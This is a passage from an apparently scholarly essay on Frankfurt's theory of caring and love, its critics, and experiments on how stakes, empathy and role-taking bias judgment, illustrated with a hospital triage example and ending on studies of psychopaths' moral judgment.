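Frankfurt returned to identification in his Tanner Lectures, which he gave at Stanford in 2004 and published as a book in 2006. He imagined a loving father who has a sudden desire to kill his son. Frankfurt argued that the desire gives the father no reason at all to kill him, because a desire supplies reasons only if the person accepts it as his own, and the father completely rejects this one. Some philosophers would say instead that the desire gives him a weak reason, which much stronger reasons outweigh.

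Aristotle thought that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. Frankfurt thought instead that people take responsibility for an attitude by identifying with it, whether or not they brought it about. A nurse may have learned her sympathy for the sick from a strict religious upbringing she did not choose, but the sympathy is still hers if she stands behind it. This view also matters for whether an AI with trained attitudes could care in this sense.

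Frankfurt added that someone who renounces an inclination and struggles conscientiously against it is no longer responsible for still having it. That may be fair to her, but it does not help B if she still acts on the inclination. A physician could sincerely disown a prejudice she grew up with and still spend less time at B's bedside. Whether she identifies with the prejudice matters more for deciding whether to blame her than for predicting how accurate her ranking will be.

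### From wanting to caring

People want many things they do not care about. Frankfurt's example is an idle urge to flick away a crumb. You may be willing to act on the urge, but you wouldn't mind if it vanished. Caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it. Someone who cares about learning Greek is bothered when she notices she hasn't opened the book for a month, and does something to revive her interest.

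By this standard, Smith's humane European does not care about the earthquake in China. He is sorry about it, but he soon returns to his business and does not feel that he has neglected anything. Passing concern like his might still be enough for some judgments. A physician who is concerned about A and B only for the twenty minutes it takes to read their charts may rank them as well as one whose commitment has lasted for years. The commitment is more useful at the end of a night shift, when the feeling has worn off and there are more charts to read.

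Caring also does not require much feeling. Frankfurt said that love is "not affective or cognitive, but strictly volitional", meaning that it consists in what moves a person to act and what she cannot help counting as a reason. A nurse who feels little but never lets herself skip a patient's medication may care more, in his sense, than a visitor in tears. Little and Nussbaum can therefore draw only limited support from his theory, since they valued concern largely because they thought emotions could reveal what matters.

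In *The importance of what we care about* (1982), Frankfurt described a mother who is tempted to abandon her child but finds that she cannot. Sakovich (2016), in *The Duty to Truthfulness*, quotes his explanation that she is probably not thinking about her duty. The way she cares about the child, and about herself as its mother, stops her. Another mother in similar circumstances might be able to leave, and Frankfurt saw no inconsistency in that. He called such limits *volitional necessities*. They differ from an unwilling addict's craving because the person fully endorses them, as this mother does in not wanting to become able to leave.

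A volitional necessity can also stop a judge from carrying out a correct judgment. Frankfurt observed that someone may think an action appropriate, "or even mandated", and still find that he cannot go through with it. A's sister might read both charts accurately, conclude that B should have the bed, and be unable to sign the form. That inability would be a reason for her to step aside even if her judgment were perfect, whereas most arguments for recusal are about distorted judgment or the appearance of it.

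### Love and partiality

For Frankfurt, love is a kind of caring, a concern for the existence and the good of its object for that object's own sake, and nobody can start or stop it just by deciding to. He did not mean infatuation or lust. He wrote that the object "can be almost anything", and his list includes a person, a group, a tradition, a quality of experience, and ideals, moral or not. In his view, love does not have to be a response to merit. Parents sometimes love children in whom they see no particular merit, and Frankfurt thought children generally seem valuable to their parents because the parents love them.

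A lover will not accept a substitute for what she loves. Quinn's review of Frankfurt's 2004 book *The Reasons of Love* contrasts this with a wish to comfort the afflicted, which comforting any afflicted person would satisfy. In the book, Frankfurt also calls love a "disinterested concern" because the lover has no ulterior purpose. She is not disinterested in the legal sense, though, since her love gives her a stake in how her beloved fares.

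Frankfurt then made partiality part of his definition of love. He wrote that a beloved's need for help gives the lover a reason that "takes precedence, other things being equal", over reasons to give comparable help to something she does not love. If A and B have equal needs and the physician loves only A, she will see more reason to help A. If she gave their needs equal weight, she would not love A in Frankfurt's sense.

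The definition does not specify how partial she must be. Suppose she sees the harms accurately, at 60 for A and 80 for B, but multiplies A's harm by a number above 1 because she loves him. If the number is 1.2, A's harm counts as 72 and she still ranks B first. She mistakenly ranks A first only if the number is more than four-thirds. The phrase "other things being equal" might even mean that love only breaks ties. But Frankfurt also described the lover's reasons as "often decisively preemptive", which suggests that the number can be large.

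The result is different if she loves both patients equally. She will suffer whichever of them goes without the bed, but more if it is B, because he stands to lose more. Her stake in the outcome therefore favours the right answer, and if A had more to lose, it would favour A. But a third patient, C, who arrives an hour later and whom she does not love, has reason to worry. Since no hospital can find physicians who love everyone on the ward, a general wish to see sick people treated seems a safer qualification for triage than love.

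### What makes anything important

One might hope that a sensible person would love only what is really important. Frankfurt denied that anything is important in itself. He argued as follows:

1. A thing is important only if it makes a difference.
2. Some differences are trivial, so the difference must itself be important.
3. To know whether that difference is important, we would have to know whether it makes a further important difference, and so on without end.
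4. The only way to stop is to reach something that a person actually cares about.

A thing can be important to people without their knowing it. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health. But according to Frankfurt, nothing would be important to a person who cared about nothing.

The argument shows that some things must be important without making a further important difference, but it does not show that those things must be what people care about. Someone could stop instead at a child's agony, and say that it matters whether or not anyone cares about it. Frankfurt would fairly ask how we could know that, but his opponents could ask him why caring about a thing should be enough to make it important.

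Frankfurt thought people cannot choose what is important to them. Nearly everyone cares about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and having some contact with other people, and nobody can stop caring about these things at will. He thought morality describes what people with such needs require of one another. This makes morality objective in the limited sense that it does not depend on what anyone wants it to be.

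He used the same idea to answer Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agreed that the preference involves no logical error, but said we would rightly call anyone who had it a lunatic. Such a person is *volitionally irrational*, because he is willing to choose what we could not bring ourselves to choose. Even deliberating about it would show that something was wrong with him. This resembles Smith's remark about the man and his little finger, except that Smith appealed to conscience and Frankfurt to the limits of what people can care about.

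These limits exclude very little that would worry a patient. Frankfurt's main examples of volitional irrationality are people who love death, disability or misery for their own sake. A man devoted to his clan and indifferent to everyone else has ordinary human needs and may reason perfectly well. Quinn points out that someone can be wholehearted while "loving horrendously bad things", and so lead a thoroughly wicked life. Frankfurt did not claim otherwise. The New York Sun's *Contemplating the Philosophy of Love* quotes him as saying that the function of love "is not to make people good", but to make their lives meaningful.

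### The corrections Frankfurt allowed

Frankfurt still thought that people can make mistakes about what to care about. Two of their loves may conflict, and they may have to learn more about each to discover which matters more to them. They may misunderstand what they love, as when someone devotes herself to a charity without knowing how it spends its money. And they often do not know what they really care about.

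These corrections are useful, but they all start from what the person already loves. Even if the sister learns everything about A and about herself, and finds no conflict among her loves, she may still care nothing for B. Frankfurt thought there would then be "nothing else to get right".

Frankfurt had argued that we cannot begin by asking what we ought to care about, because any standard we use to answer will come from what we already care about. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, replies that inquiry into facts also has to begin with beliefs we already hold, and that this is harmless as long as we can revise them along the way. This seems right. A physician can widen her concern without setting aside everything she cares about. She may at first care only about patients like herself, then realise that their fear is what moves her and that patients unlike her are frightened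 too.

Frankfurt accepted that other people's loves may require them to destroy what we love, even when neither side has made a mistake that could be corrected. There may then be nothing to do except "to separate or to slug it out". He called this discouraging, but thought it was a fact of life, not a defect in his theory. Hobbes would have said that this is why people need an arbitrator. Frankfurt could agree, since most people care about peace, but he could not promise the losing side that the arbitrator had got anything right beyond what they and the arbitrator happened to care about.

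### Whether the object has to be worth loving

The American philosopher Susan Wolf agreed with Frankfurt that love gives people its own reasons to act. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she describes staying up all night to sew a butterfly costume for her daughter, which she did neither for her own benefit nor out of duty. But she thought that a life is meaningful only if the person loves things worth loving and acts on that love. A teenager who signs over his trust fund to a cult does not meet this condition, nor does a woman who builds her life around a pet goldfish.

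She had made a similar case against Frankfurt in 2002. According to Sakovich, Frankfurt answered that his account did not need objective value. He thought loving is valuable in itself, whatever its object. John Cottingham, another critic, complained that this leaves only "a depressing tautology", that people care about what they care about.

Wolf is persuasive that the teenager has made more than a mistake about himself. But her condition that the object of love be worthy does not make love a better qualification for judging. A's sister meets that condition, since her brother is clearly a worthy object of love. Wolf also explicitly defends acting for a friend even when helping someone else would do more good. She was describing a good life, and a person can live one and still be the wrong person to decide who gets the bed.

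### Caring that blinds

*The Moral, the Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (*Philosophy*, 2001; online 2002) disputes Frankfurt's principle that whatever a person cares about is important to him. It accepts that caring can make something important, but argues that caring can also blind a person to what is really important to him and strengthen his false belief that what he cares about matters.

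A physician might care so much about her unit's record for short waiting times that she no longer notices how much less it matters to her than her patients do. Frankfurt could call this ignorance of herself, which he had already said needs correcting. But if caring keeps her from noticing, she is least likely to correct her ignorance where she most needs to. The paper is about what is important to the person who cares, and the claim that caring blinds her to other people's interests goes further. In this case it seems to go only a little further, since the patients who wait longest may be those with the most complicated needs.

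### Caring as a pattern of emotions

Bennett Helm argued that Frankfurt had misdescribed caring. In his papers of the 1980s and 1990s, Frankfurt had said roughly that a person cares about something if she endorses her desire for it and is satisfied with that endorsement, with no urge to change it. In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm offers examples to show that this is neither sufficient nor necessary. Someone may want to be moved by a desire to help the victims of a distant famine, and feel no conflict about it, yet not care about them. A parent whose child has rejected him may wish he cared less, but still care. A housewife may take great pride in a well-run home without ever thinking about whether she wants to.

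Helm proposed that caring consists mainly of a consistent pattern of emotions and desires. Someone who cares about a goal is afraid when something threatens it, hopeful when it seems within reach, and angry at people who get in the way. A single emotion is not enough, because it might be a fluke. The emotions must be consistent with one another, and would have to remain so if circumstances changed.

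Frankfurt's lectures contain a partial answer to the famine example. A person who would do nothing to sustain her desire does not care by the standard he used in 2004. The rejected parent is harder for him to explain. To keep the discussion simple, he stipulated that lovers are never ambivalent, though he admitted that real people usually are.

Helm's account also better explains why a caring physician might notice more. If she cares about B, she is disposed to be alarmed by signs that he is in trouble, such as a wince. Frankfurt's grim nurse might have no such reaction, though she would never skip his medication. But the same dispositions would make a physician who cared only about A quick to feel alarm for him and anger at anyone who favoured B.

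Both philosophers left room for people to change what they care about, though not by simply deciding to. Helm's main example is Martin, an executive who knows that his devotion to work is hurting his family but feels no great loss. He resolves to care more about them, and at first must make himself do things that still feel like chores. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* goes further, arguing against Frankfurt that people can form their own cares without first discovering things they cannot help caring about. If Martin can succeed, a hospital might reasonably ask its triage officers to spend time with the kinds of patients they tend to overlook.

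### In defence of mixed feelings

Frankfurt admired wholeheartedness and thought that a divided will was like a self-contradictory belief. Moran objects that two conflicting desires may both be for something good, whereas contradictory beliefs cannot both be true. Someone who cannot have both things has no reason yet to think that either is not worth wanting. Moran also warns that people can become wholehearted by ceasing to care about the option they gave up.

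This is a particular danger for a judge. Giving the bed to B does not make A's loss any smaller. If the physician eases her discomfort by deciding that A was never very ill, she will be slow to send for him when another bed comes free. Quinn suggests that people may do better to manage inner conflict than to get rid of it, which is probably good advice for anyone who has to turn patients away.

### What follows if people can care about anything

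Since people can care about almost anything, it is tempting to conclude that caring has nothing to do with judging well. The argument would go like this:

1. A person can care about almost anything, good or bad.
2. So a person can care deeply and still judge badly.
3. So caring is not sufficient for good judgment.
4. So caring is not necessary for good judgment.

The argument is sound through the third line, but the fourth does not follow. People can read almost anything, and many keen readers would make terrible physicians, but a physician still has to be able to read to work from a chart. Similarly, the fact that people can care about almost anything does not show whether caring is necessary for good moral judgment. To settle that, we would need to know how well people judge when they care about nothing relevant.

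The premise does show that asking whether a judge cares is too vague, because her likely mistakes depend on what she cares about.

| What the physician cares about | What she stands to lose | A mistake she might make |
|---|---|---|
| Her brother, A | His wellbeing, if B gets the bed | Ranking A first |
| A and B equally | Something either way, but more if the needier patient goes without | Neglecting C |
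| Her record of accurate rankings | Her record, if she is wrong and someone checks | Taking less trouble when nobody will check |
| The hospital's good name | The good name, if a family complains | Favouring the family that is likelier to complain |
| Chess | Nothing | Hurrying home to a game |

A judge can also be right for a bad reason. B's wife would rank B first because he is her husband, and she would be correct only because he happens to be the needier patient.

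On Frankfurt's account, someone who cared about nothing would have no reason to rank patients or to do anything else. So anyone who judges for reasons must care about something, but it could be their salary or the satisfaction of solving puzzles. Even this requirement may be too strong. In 1971, Frankfurt allowed that a wanton can deliberate about how to get what he wants, so a wanton who enjoyed comparing charts might compare them very well. The hospital would have a problem if he stopped enjoying it, because he would not mind having stopped.

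### A judge who loves justice

Frankfurt includes moral ideals among the things people can love. If the physician loves justice, then by his definition she gains when people get what they are due, loses when they do not, and puts justice ahead of comparable things she does not love. She might therefore seem as partial as the sister.

She is not partial to A or to B. Before she reads the charts, she has nothing to gain from either patient getting the bed. Afterwards she wants B to have it, but she would want A to have it if the charts were reversed. She could state her desire without naming anyone, so it passes Firth's test for being disinterested. She does have a stake in being right, and it is unusually reliable because she loses something when she wrongs a patient who has no family to complain, even if nobody ever finds out.

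She does favour justice over other values. She might insist on a formal review of the ranking when both families would rather have a quick answer and some peace. Wolf suggests there may be no such thing as caring too much about morality, but the two families might reasonably disagree. Still, the review burdens both families equally, so it does not make her partial to either.

Many people who say they love justice love something narrower. Lord Hoffmann's charity aimed to abolish torture, a just cause, but only one side in the Pinochet appeal was arguing for it. A useful test is whether what the judge loves could do equally well whichever side won. That is true of a fair hearing but usually not of a campaign, however good.

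Anger is another danger. Frankfurt held that we feel moral anger because a wrongdoer deliberately injures something we love. On this view, a judge who loves justice and believes that a defendant is guilty is in something like the position of a victim. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson had instead described moral indignation as resentment on behalf of someone else, when one's own interests are not involved. That would make the judge a bystander, which is easier for courts to accept. But he also warned that such attitudes are "a prime realm of self-deception".

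A judge who loved justice would dread convicting an innocent person as well as acquitting a guilty one. If only wrongful acquittals upset her, she probably loves punishment, though others may realise this before she does. Sakovich argues that people can live consistently by what they care about only if they are honest with themselves, and that is difficult for someone who is proud of being just. Helm's account suggests that colleagues can help, since over many cases they can see what alarms her and what does not.

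Even a sincere love of justice would leave much undecided. Two physicians who loved justice equally might disagree about whether it required them to save B or to save A and a third patient together. Their love would also not make them perceptive. It would give them a reason to find out what B stands to lose, since they could not treat him justly otherwise, but they might still fail to notice him wince.

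The physician may also love both justice and her brother. Frankfurt saw no convincing argument that morality must always come first, so in his view she would have to discover which she loved more. She might not know until she had the form in front of her, and B's family would have even less idea. Under a recusal rule she would not make the decision, so nobody would need to know.

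## Experiments on how stakes and empathy bias judgment, 1993 to 2020

In everyday disputes it is hard to tell whether a stake has distorted someone's judgment. A motorcyclist who sues a driver may believe he deserves a large award because he wants the money, or he may be suing because he does deserve it. Researchers can separate these explanations by assigning people to sides at random. If people read the same file and their judgments differ by assigned side, the merits of the case cannot explain the difference.

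### A Texas accident claim

The economists George Loewenstein and Linda Babcock and several colleagues based a series of experiments on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver who had hit him. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. Two students, one playing each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that they had the same material. Each wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed the award made by a Texas judge who had read the same pages. They then had half an hour to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the students, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

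Students earned an extra $1 if their guess came within $5,000 of the judge's award, as much as they earned by moving the settlement $10,000 in their favor. They therefore had a stake in being right as well as in the outcome. Exaggerating the guess could not change the award, because the judge had already ruled.

In the first experiment, published in 1993, 80 pairs of undergraduates and law students played a motorcyclist and a driver negotiating a legal settlement. The amount the motorcyclists considered fair averaged about $17,700 more than the drivers' amount, and their guesses of what the judge would award averaged about $14,500 more. Pairs whose views were further apart were less likely to settle.

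Stubborn people might both hold extreme views and refuse to compromise, so the bias may not have caused the failures to settle. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, therefore varied when 94 pairs of students learned their roles. Half knew their roles before reading the case file, and the others learned them only after reading it and recording their views. The gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was about $18,600 in the first group and about $6,900 in the second. Students in the second group had no side to favour when they guessed, so their gap was probably due to chance. In the first group, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent in the second.

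All the students negotiated with the same money at stake, so the bias depended on whether they knew their side while reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, much as Kunda's work on motivated reasoning would predict. If that is right, a hospital could reduce the bias by removing names from patients' charts. A physician who ranked two anonymous patients before learning that one was her brother would be like the students who learned their roles after reading.

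Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles before reading. But the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data found more evidence for no effect than for an effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, which seems generous. Their data did support the proposed mechanism, because the self-serving way students weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of learning their role early. Other experiments also find that people favour the side they are assigned, so the bias is probably real, but the 1995 figures may exaggerate how much settlement depends on when people learn their roles.

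Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy. They gave the case to 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards their course grades, and asked about half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award was $21,783 in pairs without this instruction and $4,676 in pairs with it. Nine of the 26 pairs without the instruction failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs with it. The groups were small, and the students may have taken the instruction as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

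Other remedies did worse. When the researchers simply told participants about the bias, the participants expected it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, writing an essay from the other side's point of view did not work either. This is a slight problem for Hume and Smith, who relied on imagining how things look from another point of view. They could reply that they wanted people to imagine the view of an uninvolved onlooker, and that an opponent's view is just as partial as one's own.

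Some evidence of the same bias comes from outside the laboratory. Babcock and Loewenstein asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable, and each side tended to choose districts that helped its case. But as Autor points out, the negotiators may have been answering strategically, and they were not randomly assigned to their sides.

### Konow's test of Smith's spectator

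Nobody in the accident experiments decided the case from outside it. James Konow wanted to know how such a person's views would compare with those of the two sides. Konow (2008), in *The Moral High Ground*, surveyed 1,383 undergraduates at a US university between 2003 and 2006, using six short policy cases inspired by Smith's idea of an impartial spectator. The students had to decide:

- how much a pulp mill should cut the waste it puts into a river
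- how much a driver should pay an injured motorcyclist
- how a hospital should divide its budget between emergency and preventive care
- how two people should split $100 for stuffing envelopes
- how much support the state should give a man finishing high school
- how much a camera company should invest in its declining film division.

Each case came in 12 versions, one for each combination of three roles and four sets of information. No student saw more than one version of the same case, and at least 50 students answered each version.

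In the pulp mill case, some students imagined living downstream in a house their great-grandfather had built. Others imagined working at the mill to support their infant children and elderly parents. Konow told a third group, which had no stake, that the mill was in a different region of the country. He asked all of them what the Environmental Protection Agency should do, not what would suit them.

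Everyone learned that cutting the waste would reduce various harms but would also eliminate some of the mill's 400 jobs. The table shows what Konow added in the other versions. The gaps are averages over all six cases, after he converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Information | What it added in the pulp mill case | Gap between the opposed stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Basic only | Nothing | 14.6 |
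| Basic and relevant | A 30% cut removes the smell and costs 10 jobs. A 60% cut makes the river safe and costs 20. A 100% cut brings back one more type of fish and costs all 400 | 2.6 |
| Basic and irrelevant | The union opposes any regulation, and the homeowners want the discharges eliminated | 8.4 |
| All three | Both of the above | 8.9 |

With basic information, the uninvolved students' average answer fell between those of the opposed stakeholders in all six cases. Relevant information narrowed the gap between the stakeholders' answers until it was no longer statistically significant. Adding irrelevant information to the basic version also narrowed the gap, which Konow had not predicted. But when students already had the relevant information, the gap was larger with the irrelevant information than without it. This matters in practice because a real file usually contains both relevant and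 irrelevant information.

When given only basic information, students with no stake gave answers that varied about as widely as the stakeholders' did. Relevant information reduced the variance in answers by more than 40 per cent on average, whatever the students' role.

Konow's findings depend heavily on which information he counted as relevant, and he used the uninvolved students' answers to decide. Information was relevant if adding it to the basic version shifted their average answer at the strict 0.1 per cent significance level. It was irrelevant if adding it to the relevant version produced no significant shift, even at the lenient 10 per cent level. He sometimes revised a passage until it met one of these conditions. Konow argued that this was not circular, because he sorted the information by its effect on uninvolved students and then tested its effect on stakeholders' bias.

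This reply is fair, but the definition still depends on what moves uninvolved people, which may not be what should move them. In the hospital case, the information that counted as irrelevant was that patients had to book preventive appointments at least six months ahead. Anyone who needed one would surely have thought that relevant. By the same definition, a sad story about one mill worker would count as relevant if it changed enough students' minds.

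Some of the relevant passages also came close to stating an answer. In the high school case, students read that a person's basic needs cost $800 a month. In the camera case, they read that the company's analysts recommended spending $1 billion on the film division. Some students may have agreed only because they had read the same suggested number. The pulp mill case is better evidence because it gave several possible cuts and left the students to compare them.

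Konow treated views that fell between those of the opposed stakeholders as unbiased, following Aristotle's idea that virtue lies in a mean. But suppose the downstream residents want a 60 per cent cut, the workers want 40 per cent and the uninvolved students choose 50. If the right answer is 60, the residents are correct despite their stake, and the students are wrong. A middle position shows only that a judge leans less towards either side than the two sides do. Konow also required agreement among the uninvolved, but this is limited evidence that they are right, since ancient Athenians with no personal stake in infanticide mostly agreed that it was acceptable.

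Konow noted that his method faces a further difficulty because stakeholders often know more than outsiders. They presumably know best which issues matter to them, and they may better understand how local institutions work. He suggested that outsiders could watch or even join the stakeholders' discussions before giving their views, which would partly answer Iris Marion Young's objection to officials who decide without consulting anyone. The experiment could not show what stakeholders know, because Konow wrote all the information himself and students who imagined living by the river had no experience of it.

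Facts do not always bring opposing sides together. Konow acknowledged in *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2006) that researchers usually think information gives people more ways to justify self-serving views. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reported a bargaining experiment in which background information made negotiators' views of fairness more self-serving. This result may be compatible with Konow's, because his relevant passages were short and mostly supported the same conclusion, whereas a long and ambiguous file gives each side more to choose from.

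### Dividing real money

Konow's students only imagined having a stake. In *Social Preferences and Moral Biases*, Croson and Konow (2009) used real money and 300 undergraduates. In the first round of some sessions, one person, X, chose how to split $10 with another, Y. In other sessions, the researchers chose the split at random. In a surprise second round, either Y or an outsider, Z, divided $20 between X and Y. Y could keep whatever X did not get, while Z received a fixed $20 regardless of the split.

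When the first split was random, outsiders gave X an average of $10.13, almost exactly half, while Y gave $8.23. When X had chosen the split, outsiders gave $9.66 and Y gave $6.49. Of the 30 people who divided the money as Y after X had chosen the first split, 13 gave less on average than the least generous outsider, but only one gave X nothing throughout, so a few very greedy people do not explain Y's low averages. The outsiders also agreed with one another much more closely than the people in Y's role did.

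Croson and Konow then compared how people responded to good and bad treatment. The figures below show how much of the $20 went to X.

| What Y got from the first $10 | Y decides | Outsider decides |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $4, by chance | $6.19 | $7.78 |
| $0 to $4, because X chose it | $3.67 | $5.92 |
| $6 to $10, by chance | $10.28 | $12.49 |
| $6 to $10, because X chose it | $9.32 | $13.39 |

Y, who had a stake, punished a mean X by giving 40 per cent less than to an X who had been lucky. Outsiders gave a mean X 24 per cent less. Neither Y nor the outsiders gave significantly more to a generous X than to one whose loss was random. Croson and Konow concluded that people with a stake punish more and reward less than outsiders do.

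The evidence that Y was unusually vengeful is weaker than it looks, because Y made money by punishing X. Y gave X less than outsiders did even when X had chosen nothing, so some of the difference was ordinary self-interest. X's meanness cost X $2.52 when Y decided and $1.86 when an outsider did, but the regression that Croson and Konow report does not test whether that gap is statistically significant.

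That case was also easy for an uninvolved judge. Nobody had earned the money or needed it more, so an equal split was an obvious answer and the judge had nothing to find out. *Equity versus Equality* (Konow, Saijo and Akai, 2020) made the choice harder by having people perform a task first. Uninvolved judges preferred to pay people in proportion to what they had contributed. Anonymous stakeholders chose allocations between proportional and equal shares. People who had met and talked with their recipients shared more equally with them, but behaved more selfishly towards people outside the group.

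Here the uninvolved people mostly favoured one of the two rules rather than a compromise between them. Whether they were right depends on whether proportional pay is fairer than equal pay, which no experiment can settle. The results for groups are more worrying for a judge who gets to know one of the parties, because after a short conversation people treated their partners more equally and outsiders worse.

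### A child on a waiting list

Concern for someone else can also bias a judge, even when she has nothing to gain. The American psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades studying what he called *empathic concern*. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he defines it as emotion directed towards someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. He argues that it produces a genuine wish for that person's welfare. This is concern in the everyday sense, and it can begin within minutes, unlike Frankfurt's lasting kind of caring.

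In 1995, Batson and his colleagues published two experiments on whether empathy makes people unfair. In the better-known one, 60 students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill ten-year-old who was waiting for a charity to provide a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. The researchers asked half the students to listen objectively and the other half to imagine how Sheri felt. They then let each student choose whether to move her off the waiting list into a group that would get help immediately. The students knew that moving her would make children the charity had placed ahead of her wait longer.

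Sheri was moved up by 73 per cent of the students who had imagined her feelings, compared with 33 per cent of those who had listened objectively. None of the students knew her or stood to gain anything, except perhaps feeling better about her.

The other experiment helps to explain why. Students had to assign two workers to tasks, one with pleasant consequences for the worker and one with unpleasant ones. Those who felt empathy for one worker were more likely to give that worker the pleasant task instead of using a fair method, yet they agreed with everyone else that favouring a worker was less fair and less moral. Unlike the motorcyclists, who had persuaded themselves that they deserved more money, the students who favoured a worker knew they were being unfair.

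Batson's experiment supports Senator Sessions's worry about empathy for one party. But the students heard only from Sheri. If they had heard from every child on the list, they might have left the order alone, or they might have been too upset to decide. The experiment did not test this. Students who had just been told to imagine Sheri's feelings may also have thought the researchers expected them to help her.

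A third of the listeners told to be objective also moved Sheri up. Some may have felt sorry for her anyway, since it is hard to listen to a dying child objectively. A hospital could cause the same problem by letting only one of two families plead with the triage officer, even if the officer didn't care more about either patient to begin with.

### People who take a side for work

Forensic psychologists who testify in court are supposed to give the same opinion whichever side pays them. This is hard to check in real cases because lawyers deliberately look for experts who are likely to agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues avoided this problem by deceiving the experts.

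In one experiment, researchers paid 108 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous offenders were. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All scored the same four files on two widely used measures of risk. Big Think reports that the files came from real past cases. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which is big enough to matter in court. The bias was stronger on the measure that left more to the expert's judgment, which fits Kunda's finding that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can justify them.

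Murrie later sent the experts their scores. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they still did not think they were biased themselves. The experiment cannot show exactly what caused the bias. The experts may have hoped for more work from the same lawyers, liked them, or adopted their view of the case.

Law students show a similar bias when no client or fee is involved. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, ran a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading in classes at two leading US law schools. He randomly assigned 391 students to argue for the government, argue for the defendant, or act as judge. The students then predicted in an anonymous survey who would win the case. Over half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20 per cent of those who had argued for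 the defendant. The share among judges fell between the two.

Most of the students had learned their role no more than 40 minutes before the survey. Their bias was, if anything, greater than that of students who had known their role for five days, though Spamann did not assign the preparation time at random. In the last two semesters, he reminded half the students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but this made no detectable difference. Men and women showed about the same bias and were equally confident in their predictions.

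These students had almost nothing to gain from which side won, and no reason to persuade anyone by the time they answered. Spamann notes that such a bias often outlasts the role that caused it, which makes a simple desire to win a less likely explanation. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* suggests that memory may also play a part, because the arguments people make in one role come to mind more easily in the next and influence their later judgments.

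In this light, it looks sensible that the AMA's rule makes the treating physician the patient's advocate and therefore bars her from allocating the bed. A physician who spends the morning arguing that patient A needs a scan may overrate A's claim to the bed that afternoon, even if she cares no more about A than about patient B.

### Which mechanism each study isolates

These studies are sometimes treated as evidence for a single bias, but the researchers changed different things.

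| Study | What the researchers varied | Mechanism it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* | Whether students knew their side while reading | Reading the evidence selectively |
| Babcock and colleagues | Whether students listed their own weaknesses | Neglecting the other side's arguments |
| Konow | Imagined role, and the facts supplied | A stake shifting views of what is right, mainly when the facts leave room |
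| Croson and Konow | Whether the person dividing the money could keep it | Giving oneself more |
| Konow and colleagues | Whether people had a stake, and whether they had met | Group ties changing how people share |
| Batson and colleagues | Whether students imagined Sheri's feelings | Giving one person priority, without self-interest |
| *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* | Which side experts thought had hired them | Loyalty to an employer |
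| Spamann | Which side students argued | Having argued a case |

These mechanisms need different remedies. Suppose A's sister ranks him first because she has overlooked the worst entries on B's chart. Listing the reasons B should have the bed might correct her judgment, just as a similar exercise helped the MBA students. But if she is like Batson's students, she already knows that B has the stronger claim and would learn nothing from the list. Someone else would have to decide, or she would need a rule she was willing to follow.

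In all of these experiments, concern could do little to improve participants' judgment. The researchers wrote the files and gave everyone the same pages, so a participant who cared more could not learn anything further by asking another question or looking at a patient again. Testing whether concern helps people notice harm would require an experiment in which participants could overlook it.

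## Studies of people who lack concern and of judges with personal ties, 1994 to 2025

If concern helps people notice harms, weigh them and put effort into a case, people who feel very little of it should be worse moral judges. Psychologists have looked for this in psychopaths and in patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion. Political scientists have instead studied people with extra reason to care, asking whether judges vote differently when someone they love belongs to a group that a case affects.

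### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of empathy and remorse, a habit of manipulating people and a disregard for social rules. It varies in degree, and researchers measure it with interviews or questionnaires.

Much of the debate began with a test designed for children, in which they judge whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but pulling someone's hair is not. Psychologists call the first a conventional wrong and the second a moral wrong.

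In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to 20 men in British secure hospitals, ten of whom scored high for psychopathy. He expected the psychopaths to treat hair-pulling as lightly as talking in class. Instead they tended to say that everything was wrong, whatever the teacher said. They also mentioned the victim's suffering less often than the other men did in explaining their answers. Blair concluded that they could not tell the two kinds of wrong apart and had answered strictly to seem reformed. But men who could tell them apart might also have answered strictly to seem reformed. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that these patients were legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder, so they had a good deal to gain from looking strict.

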